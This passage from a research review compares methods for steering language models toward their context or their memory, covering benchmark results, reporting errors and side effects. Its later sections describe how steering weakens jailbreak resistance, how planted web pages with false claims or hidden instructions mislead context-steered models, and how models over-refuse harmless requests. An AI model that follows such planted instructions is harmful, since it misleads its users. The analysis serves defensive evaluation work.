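ACD and the multi-agent procedure made models much better at ignoring irrelevant passages but worse at following relevant ones. (Three people helped develop both ACD and the benchmark.) Hagström and colleagues conclude that no existing technique handles both kinds of passage well.

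When PH3 favoured memory, models followed relevant passages less often but got no better at ignoring irrelevant ones. On NQ, PH3 cut the share of conflicting passages that Qwen2.5-1.5B followed from 41.1% to 17.3%, but raised its share of correct answers only from 7.7% to 8.1%. The model must have replaced most of the answers it stopped taking from the passage with other wrong answers. PH3 worked as intended on CounterFact, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct answers under conflict from 52.2% to 88.6%. So a method that restores a memorised capital after one false sentence can still fail to restore the answer to a search query after a conflicting paragraph.

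The multi-agent procedure uses only prompts. The model first judges whether the passage is relevant, and answers without it if not. Otherwise, it answers with the passage, checks whether the answer reflects it, and revises if necessary. With this procedure, GPT-4.1's robustness on NQ rose from 52.2% to 76.0%, while the share of conflicting passages it followed fell from 54.2% to 45.7%. Models sometimes mistake disagreement for irrelevance, typically replying that "X is Y, not Z", so the passage must be irrelevant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised only 10.7% of the conflicting CounterFact sentences as relevant.

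The robustness scores on NQ are probably somewhat too low. For 14% of the supposedly irrelevant passages, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer when given the passage, which suggests that some of these passages contain the answer.

DRUID is the most realistic of the three datasets, but its "conflicting" passages differ from those in the other two. About 84% of them don't settle the claim, so the expected answer is None, and the score mostly measures how readily a model gives that answer. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards memory with PH3 raised its score on conflicting evidence from 57.1% to 81.4% but lowered its score on gold evidence from 87.8% to 3.1%, apparently because it answered None to nearly everything. For example, given the claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer and evidence that vaccination reduces it, the unsteered model answers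 False and the steered one answers None.

DRUID also has only about 17 irrelevant passages in its test set, so a single answer changes the robustness score by almost six points.

### How stable prompting is

Hagström and colleagues recommend prompting techniques for practical use because they take little compute and avoid the sharp drops of other methods. The averages on NQ support this, but some of the stability comes from the experiment's design. The search for the best prompt included the default one, which scored best for several models, so those models showed no change.

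Prompting also lowered some scores sharply. On CounterFact, the best prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cut robustness from 84.5% to 35.3%. On DRUID, GPT-4.1 mini's score on gold evidence fell from 96.6% to 82.9%, even though its prompt had done best on the validation questions. An operator who relies on a prompt should therefore test it with irrelevant passages as well as relevant ones, and on more than 200 examples.

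### Eight earlier methods on four models

Lou and colleagues compared their steering direction with eight earlier methods, including CSKS and JuICE. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B answered in free text. The table shows the results on NQ-Swap. Each cell gives the share of memory answers when steering towards memory, then the share of context answers when steering towards context.

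| Method | Llama | Qwen3 | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 33.7 / 49.4 | 46.5 / 36.7 | 32.8 / 52.6 | 42.2 / 45.8 |
| ContextFocus | 44.6 / 56.8 | 49.1 / 42.3 | 45.2 / 58.1 | 47.7 / 51.2 |
| Minder and colleagues | 53.5 / 52.3 | 50.8 / 46.1 | 58.6 / 60.7 | 52.1 / 54.6 |
| CSKS | 52.4 / 57.2 | 51.7 / 49.7 | 66.3 / 62.9 | 54.3 / 56.8 |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5 / 53.4 | 52.9 / 55.2 | 74.7 / 64.3 | 56.2 / 57.7 |
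| PH3 | 48.3 / 52.4 | 47.8 / 51.5 | 61.5 / 54.3 | 49.5 / 49.1 |
| JuICE | 53.4 / 54.5 | 53.3 / 48.4 | 78.4 / 66.9 | 57.1 / 58.3 |
| SpARE | 58.7 / 52.7 | 49.2 / 54.4 | 77.3 / 68.3 | 55.4 / 55.9 |
| Lou and colleagues | 56.8 / 55.5 | 54.6 / 56.0 | 80.9 / 65.4 | 59.0 / 60.2 |

IRCAN, the eighth earlier method, achieved gains towards memory similar to those of PH3.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of method. When steering towards memory, each of the eight earlier methods gained less than 7 points on Qwen3 and more than 12 on Gemma. Llama was easier to push towards memory and Qwen3 towards the context, whichever method Lou and colleagues used.

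This appears to be the only test of CSKS by anyone other than its developers. CSKS steered in both directions on all four models. On Llama, it was the best method for steering towards the context, scoring 57.2%. ContextFocus scored 56.8% and Lou and colleagues' own method scored 55.5%, although the paper's table marks 55.5% as the highest score in the column.

JuICE also worked on all four models. It beat CSKS on all of them when steering towards memory, and each method did better on two when steering towards context. Lou and colleagues' test is closer to a replication of JuICE than the earlier one by Pham and colleagues, which dealt with conflicts within memory and chose heads differently.

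Their own method was best in 9 of 16 comparisons, counting both steering directions on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. Many of the margins are small. For example, it beat CK-PLUG by 0.8 points when steering Qwen3 towards the context on NQ-Swap. They also ran a "random split" control with ten random seeds, and its scores typically varied by about 2 points. They don't report how much the earlier methods' scores vary, so a difference of a point or two isn't a good reason to choose one method over another.

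### How the earlier methods were set up

Lou and colleagues used validation questions to choose the strength of their own method, but they don't describe how they tuned the others. They give no steering strengths for CSKS or JuICE and don't say how they chose JuICE's heads. Poor settings could easily lower a method's score by several points.

The setup for CSKS is particularly unclear. The paper states that its experiments involved no fine-tuning, but CSKS needs two fine-tuned proxies that share the target's vocabulary. Wang and colleagues made proxies for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models but reported none for Mistral, so it isn't clear which proxies steered Mistral-7B. If the Llama proxies were the original 8B ones, they were as large as the target, which removes the main reason for using proxies.

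The results table also swaps the citations for PH3 and JuICE, and cites the paper that introduced SpARE for CK-PLUG. The PH3 and JuICE results may be swapped too. This seems unlikely, because the method labelled JuICE does better in most comparisons, as it did in Li and colleagues' own tests, but a reader can't rule it out without the code.

The scoring seems sound. To check their string matching, Lou and colleagues had a language model classify 100 outputs from each of four datasets without seeing the string-match results. The totals were close. On MacNoise, for example, string matching classified 77% of outputs as memory answers and 5% as context answers, while the language model classified 74% and 5%. They compared only totals, though, so the two methods may have disagreed about individual answers.

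### Documents, conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues then tried four methods on tasks that don't necessarily pit two answers against each other. They kept the direction they had learned on NQ-Swap. The tasks fall into three groups:

- Retrieval: RGB supplies passages that support a false answer, and CRAG supplies ordinary web search results, some of them outdated or only partly relevant.
- Memory for conversations: LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval ask about earlier parts of a dialogue.
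- Rules: IFEval and FollowBench check whether a reply obeys instructions about its format, length or content.

CSKS is missing from this part of the study. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Unsteered | ContextFocus | JuICE | CK-PLUG | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 71.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| CRAG | 26.3 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
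| LoCoMo | 9.1 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 25.7 | 27.4 | 25.6 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| LongMemEval | 42.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| IFEval | 30.7 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| FollowBench | 15.3 | 15.2 | 14.2 | 15.8 | 16.5 |

JuICE lowered the score in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and task and raised it in three. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the score on every task, including RGB, where the score fell from 72.0% to 68.5%. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues chose JuICE's heads for predicting a single token of a short answer, while these tasks require longer replies or combining several facts. The unknown settings may also have contributed.

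CK-PLUG raised the score in all 28 combinations, though often by less than a point. On LongMemEval, it beat Lou and colleagues' own method with Llama and Qwen3.

The largest gain in the study is on RGB, where Lou and colleagues' method raised Llama's score from 62.0% to 82.0%. But on RGB, a model scores by giving the false answer in the passages. In one successful case, steering changed the model's answer for who won the 2018 World Cup from France, which is correct, to Germany. In another, it changed the release date of the language model GPT-3 from June 2020 to June 2010. The test has 100 questions, so Llama gave 20 more false answers with steering. That is good evidence of control, but the same behavior would be a serious failure in a search assistant. On CRAG, where the passages are real search results and the aim is a correct answer, the method gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

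The conversation tests are also shorter than their names suggest, because Lou and colleagues limited the history to 12,000 characters, a few pages of text. For LongMemEval, they used the version that contains only the relevant conversations, so the model didn't have to find them among hundreds of others. For LoCoMo, they kept the most recent sessions that fitted the limit. That probably removed the evidence for some questions, which may partly explain why every score is below 14%.

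Some of the paper's reporting is also inconsistent. It defines a positive α as favouring memory, but its examples of successful steering on these tasks, including the World Cup answer, all use positive values and show the model's answers moving towards the passage. The sign was probably reversed in these experiments. In an appendix, several listed gains don't match the scores beside them. For example, the gain for LongMemEval is given as 3.0 points, but the score rises from 43.2 to 45.4. The small improvements on CRAG, LongMemEval and the two rule-following tests are therefore weak evidence that steering helps with such tasks.

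*That's Deprecated!* (2025) tests steering on conflicts in code generation, where a model may remember one version of a software library while the prompt describes another. Success depended on both the task and the direction of steering. Steering towards memory was easier when the model had seen the information often in training, while steering towards the context was easier when it had probably seen the information less often. The suggested explanation is that rarely seen facts leave weaker traces, which the context can override more easily.

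### Scoring the true answer

CUB and most of Lou and colleagues' tests score a model on whether it uses the intended source. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, instead scored whether the final answer was true. Their test, GRACE, takes its contexts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question appears four times, with a context that contains the correct fact, omits it, replaces it with a wrong one, or includes both the correct and the wrong fact. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero.

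On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary prompt with no steering scored 27.5 overall. CAD lowered the score to 16.3, AdaCAD to 15.0 and CK-PLUG to 11.4. None of the thirteen methods tested did well with both correct and wrong contexts.

When the contexts were correct, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods, at 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the ordinary prompt. The next table gives the results for wrong contexts, on 267 questions that Llama could answer from memory.

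| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 19.9% |
| CAD | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% |

All three gave the right answer only 11–13% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, Llama usually declined to answer. Contrastive decoding turned many of those refusals into wrong answers and recovered almost none of what the model knew.

AdaCAD's contrast strength did not indicate which source was right. On examples with a wrong context, the strength averaged 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when it wasn't. AdaCAD sets the strength from a symmetric divergence between the model's distributions with and without the context, so swapping the two would not change it.

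Pham Van and Tran also show why no fixed method can suit every operator. If a share $f$ of the contexts is correct, a method's expected score is

$$S(f)=f\,S_{\text{right}}+(1-f)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are its scores with correct and wrong contexts. This is a straight line, so two methods change places at most once as $f$ rises. Suppose AdaCAD and the ordinary prompt scored −60 and −40 with wrong contexts, which are invented figures. AdaCAD would then be the better choice only if more than 64% of the contexts were correct. An operator therefore needs an estimate of $f$, which no steering method can supply from a single question.

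Their own system uses this estimate as an input. It has the model write statements from memory before answering, and small trained components rate each statement's reliability. The system scored 35.0 on Llama, but the gain disappeared on questions where the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

CK-PLUG did poorly on GRACE but made steady gains in Lou and colleagues' tests, which measured something different. Lou and colleagues measured whether the model made better use of its context, and on RGB that meant repeating false claims. On GRACE, following the context loses points whenever the context is wrong. CK-PLUG's results also depend on its α, and a setting that suits one test may be wrong for the other.

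### Reasoning models and newer systems

These comparisons provide little evidence about models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Hagström and colleagues excluded such models so that every technique would work with the models in the benchmark. Lou and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which can reason this way, but turned the feature off. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes reasoning models, but it measures how much accuracy drops when a text and a knowledge graph disagree, which is a conflict within the context.

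Long reasoning could change the results considerably. A method that adjusts every token would act on thousands of intermediate steps, and small distortions could build up. A method that edits only the end of the prompt might lose its influence long before the model reaches an answer. The model might also detect the conflict while reasoning and resolve it without steering.

Of the three groups, Pham Van and Tran tested the most recent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but they ran CAD, AdaCAD and CK-PLUG only on the older Llama. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is the strongest commercial model in any of the comparisons. It was tested with only the two prompting techniques, because the steering methods need more access than its provider allows.

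## Side effects on other abilities and on safety

A steering method that is always on affects every request, including those with no context and those where the context and memory agree. For example, proxy steering slightly lowers scores on MMLU, whose questions normally come without a passage.

### Questions without a conflict

Lou and colleagues steered a model on questions it already answered correctly without steering, with no conflicting passage in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct.

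| Dataset | Steering towards memory | Steering towards context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0 | 85.5 |
| MacNoise | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| MemoTrap | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| CounterFact | 88.8 | 91.7 |

Steering towards memory did more damage than steering towards context on three of the four datasets, even though the model was already answering from memory. This is probably because the steering overshoots. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a question without a passage starts near (3, 1), and steering towards memory at α = 1 moves it to (5, −1). That is as far from its starting point as the conflict average of (1, 3), but in the opposite direction.

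The size of the losses is harder to interpret. Accuracy started at 100% and could only fall, so almost any disturbance would make some answers wrong. Lou and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random vector for this test, and they don't name the model.

As with proxy steering, switching the method off when a request has no passage would avoid these losses, but it wouldn't help when the passage doesn't answer the question.

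### Distracting passages

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this second case. They use "specificity" for the degree to which steering changes only what it is meant to change, and distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps a closely related behaviour. For steering towards context, this is answering correctly from memory when there is no passage.
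- Robust specificity means that it keeps the related behaviour on harder or adversarial inputs. Here, that is answering correctly from memory when the passage is a distraction.

One of their questions is who won the 1994 US college basketball championship, and the correct answer is Arkansas. The updated passage names Duke instead, and steering should make the model follow it. The distracting passage states that Kentucky won in 1996, so the right answer is still Arkansas.

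Goyal and Daumé applied five methods to four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. One method uses the difference between average activations, much as Lou and colleagues do. Three learn a vector by training, and the fifth removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one. Each method used 256 training examples from NQ-Swap. To protect the model's memory, they included training examples without a passage, paired with the original answer. They chose settings that balanced following the passage against preserving memory.

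The table gives exact-match percentages without steering, followed by the range across the five methods. The updated answer counts as correct in the first column, and the original answer counts as correct in the other two.

| Model | Updated passage | No passage | Distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
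| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

Every method made every model follow updated passages more often and had little effect when there was no passage. But accuracy with a distracting passage fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, and on the three smaller models it fell almost to zero. An operator who tested only with updated passages and with no passage would have concluded that steering was safe.

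Steering mostly preserved general abilities, with a few exceptions. One trained vector cut Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 55% to 28%, and another raised Qwen's perplexity from about 4 to 15.

The failure probably comes from the training examples, which teach the model to follow a passage when there is one and use memory when there isn't, but never include a passage it should ignore. Adding distracting passages to the training set might help, though Goyal and Daumé didn't test this. CAD, which involves no training, had the same weakness in Tao and Agrawal's tests.

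Exact match doesn't show what the models answered instead. A steered model would be scored as wrong whether it answered "Kentucky" or said that the passage doesn't mention 1994, although the second reply is much less harmful.

These results also allow a rough estimate of when steering is worthwhile. Suppose it gains $g$ on updated passages and loses $l$ on distracting ones, and that a share $d$ of the passages are distracting. The net effect is

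$$(1-d)\,g-d\,l$$

which is zero at $d=g/(g+l)$. For the difference of averages on Llama-3.1-8B, $g$ is 17 points and $l$ is 21, so steering pays only if fewer than 45% of the passages are distracting. Over all 20 combinations, the break-even share is between 36% and 56%. This assumes that every updated passage is right. If some of them are false, steering becomes harmful at a lower share.

### Refusing harmful requests

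Goyal and Daumé's second experiment is about safety, but it steers a different behaviour, the refusal of harmless requests. Models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes refuse harmless ones, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The same five methods mostly reduced these refusals. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score under such prompts fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%. On the other three models it fell by 5 to 18 points.

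Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless requests. As a result, a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer the disguised ones.

The experiment did not test whether steering towards context weakens refusals, but it shows that standard safety tests can miss such a loss. An operator who steers towards context should therefore run adversarial safety tests as well.

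### One strength for every request

A deployed system would usually apply one steering strength to many kinds of request, but a strength that keeps outputs valid on one dataset can make most of them invalid on another. When Lou and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards memory at α = 2, it gave valid outputs for 97% of ParaConflict items but for only 159 of 1,047 MacNoise items. The drop on MacNoise was sudden, as 689 outputs were still valid at α = 1.8. Steering towards context had a similar threshold on MacNoise, with valid outputs falling from 706 at α = −1.4 to 147 at α = −1.6.

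Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, made a fixed strength part of their test. They chose one strength for each method on calibration data and kept it for everything else. A method then had to pass three tests, which they call gates:

1. It changes the target behaviour strongly and consistently.
2. It costs no more than 2 percentage points on general benchmarks.
3. It keeps at least 80% of its control score under the most damaging of several changes to the prompt.

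Ding and colleagues targeted behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, but not reliance on context. Their main results, which cover refusal, compare two methods on four models. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the first gate, four passed the second and one passed the third.

The third gate is less informative than it looks. In all eight combinations, the most damaging change was rewriting the question in an encoding that looks like random characters. The models then scored 46–51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They probably couldn't read the question, in which case no steering method could have helped. The one combination that passed had a control score of only 58% before the change, so a fall to 48% left it with 83% of its score. Milder changes, such as relabelling the options or giving the model a role, are a better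 guide. They moved control scores on refusal and hallucination by between −15 and +13 points.

The second gate shows that side effects depend heavily on how a method finds its vector. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a vector made by averaging the differences between paired examples lowered reading-comprehension scores by 0.3 points. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, lowered them by 20.4 points.

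Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared methods over a range of strengths instead. Their test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. The task is to make replies express a given concept, so these results too are only indirect evidence about reliance on context. Eleven measures track side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning, bias and safety, and the suite averages them:

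$$E=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}}-x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on measure $j$ and $s_j$ is the width of its scale. For measures where a lower score is better, the order of subtraction is reversed, so a positive $E$ always means damage.

Side effects generally grew as steering became stronger. Any activation-editing method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage. One of the best methods, A-PSR, raised the concept score on the 9-billion-parameter model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but its side effects averaged 12% of each measure's range.

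Yang and colleagues also steered the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using vectors built from English examples. Steering with a difference of averages raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But relevance, also scored from 0 to 2, fell by 0.27 in English and by 0.61 in the other languages. Steering can therefore keep its intended effect on new inputs while doing more than twice as much damage, which a test of the intended effect alone would not detect.

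### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

The right strength varies, so it would help to know early whether a given strength will work. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 styles, personas and topics, such as using emojis or giving an explicit warning, and generated 1.4 million replies. A judge model labelled each reply as understeered (the target is missing), successful or oversteered (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently). As the strength rose, the success rate rose and then fell, and the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between targets.

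Their predictor, SteerBoost, works as follows:

1. Generate the first six tokens with steering, and record the residual stream $\tilde h$ at several layers.
2. Run the same tokens through the model without steering to get $h$.
3. Compute how well the change lines up with the steering vector $v$, as $\cos(\tilde h-h,\,v)$, along with related measures.
4. Give these numbers to a set of decision trees, which predict one of the three labels.

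When the vector was a difference of averages, the predictor had a macro-F1 score of about 0.72 on targets it had not seen in training. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the three labels, and a perfect score is 1. The predictor identified at least 87% of oversteered replies, which is useful because steering has damaged the answer in these replies. It was less reliable at telling success from understeering, and mislabelled 20–37% of successful replies as understeered.

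Fan and colleagues then used the predictor to search for a strength for each prompt, trying up to 20 of the most promising strengths in turn and stopping when the judge approved a reply. This search succeeded about 98% as often as an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

This method would be hard to transfer to conflicts between context and memory, because a judge can detect emojis from the reply alone but not whether Lyon or Paris was the right answer. The predictor could still flag strengths that would produce nonsense.

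### False and planted documents

Steering towards context also makes a model easier to mislead. Anyone who can edit a page that a search tool retrieves can plant a false claim, and a steered model gives that claim more weight. Lou and colleagues' gains on RGB, for example, consisted of extra false answers.

In their NQ-Swap tests at four levels of evidence, steering raised Llama's share of false answers by 6 points at the lowest level but only 1.3 points at the highest, where the unsteered model already gave the false answer 73.5% of the time. Steering therefore makes weak evidence more effective, but an attacker who can supply a lot of evidence gains little from it. The risk also depends on the question. On those that Lou and colleagues classed as hard, steering raised the share of false answers from 64.2% to 74.3%.

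Steering a model toward its context can also remove its warning that an answer is wrong, which a reader would need. When asked which country joined Mexico and the United States in NAFTA, and given a passage that named Brooklyn, Gemma first answered Canada. At an intermediate steering strength, it answered Brooklyn and then added that this was incorrect. At full strength, it answered only Brooklyn.

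A prompt can create the same risk, as it did when Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow outdated documents. Any method that makes a model rely more on its context creates this risk.

These tests all use false facts, but a planted document can also contain instructions, such as to recommend a certain product. Lou and colleagues' direction slightly improved how well models obeyed instructions in the prompt. It might also make them more likely to obey instructions hidden in a retrieved page, but that would need a separate test.

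### Steering only when it is needed

Much of this damage comes from applying steering to requests that didn't need it. A system could instead steer only when it detects a conflict between the context and the model's memory, or set the steering strength separately for each request.

There is good evidence that this helps in easy cases. Token-level gates avoid most of the harm when the passage agrees with memory. Fan and colleagues' search, which chooses a strength for each prompt, succeeded more often than a single strength per target chosen on training data. Another safeguard is to reject settings that change the model's output distribution too much. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for steering refusal, hallucination and bias, applies such a filter by default, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

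Distracting passages are harder to handle because they can look like conflicts. The sentence about Kentucky may pull the model away from Arkansas just as a real correction would, and a detector that responds to disagreement would then strengthen the steering when it shouldn't. The system therefore also needs to check whether the passage answers the question. Hagström and colleagues' multi-agent procedure includes such a check, but while it improved robustness, it reduced faithfulness somewhat.

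A detector also can't distinguish a true correction from a false one, as Pham Van and Tran's test of AdaCAD showed. Varying the steering strength doesn't remove side effects by itself either. A-PSR adjusts its strength for each token and still had the side effects that Yang and colleagues measured.

Knowing where a text came from could help more than further analysis of the model's predictions. An operator could steer the model towards context when the text comes from an internal database that outsiders can't edit, and leave steering off for pages from the open web. This would limit the damage from a planted page, but the database would still need to be accurate and the search would need to find the right entry.
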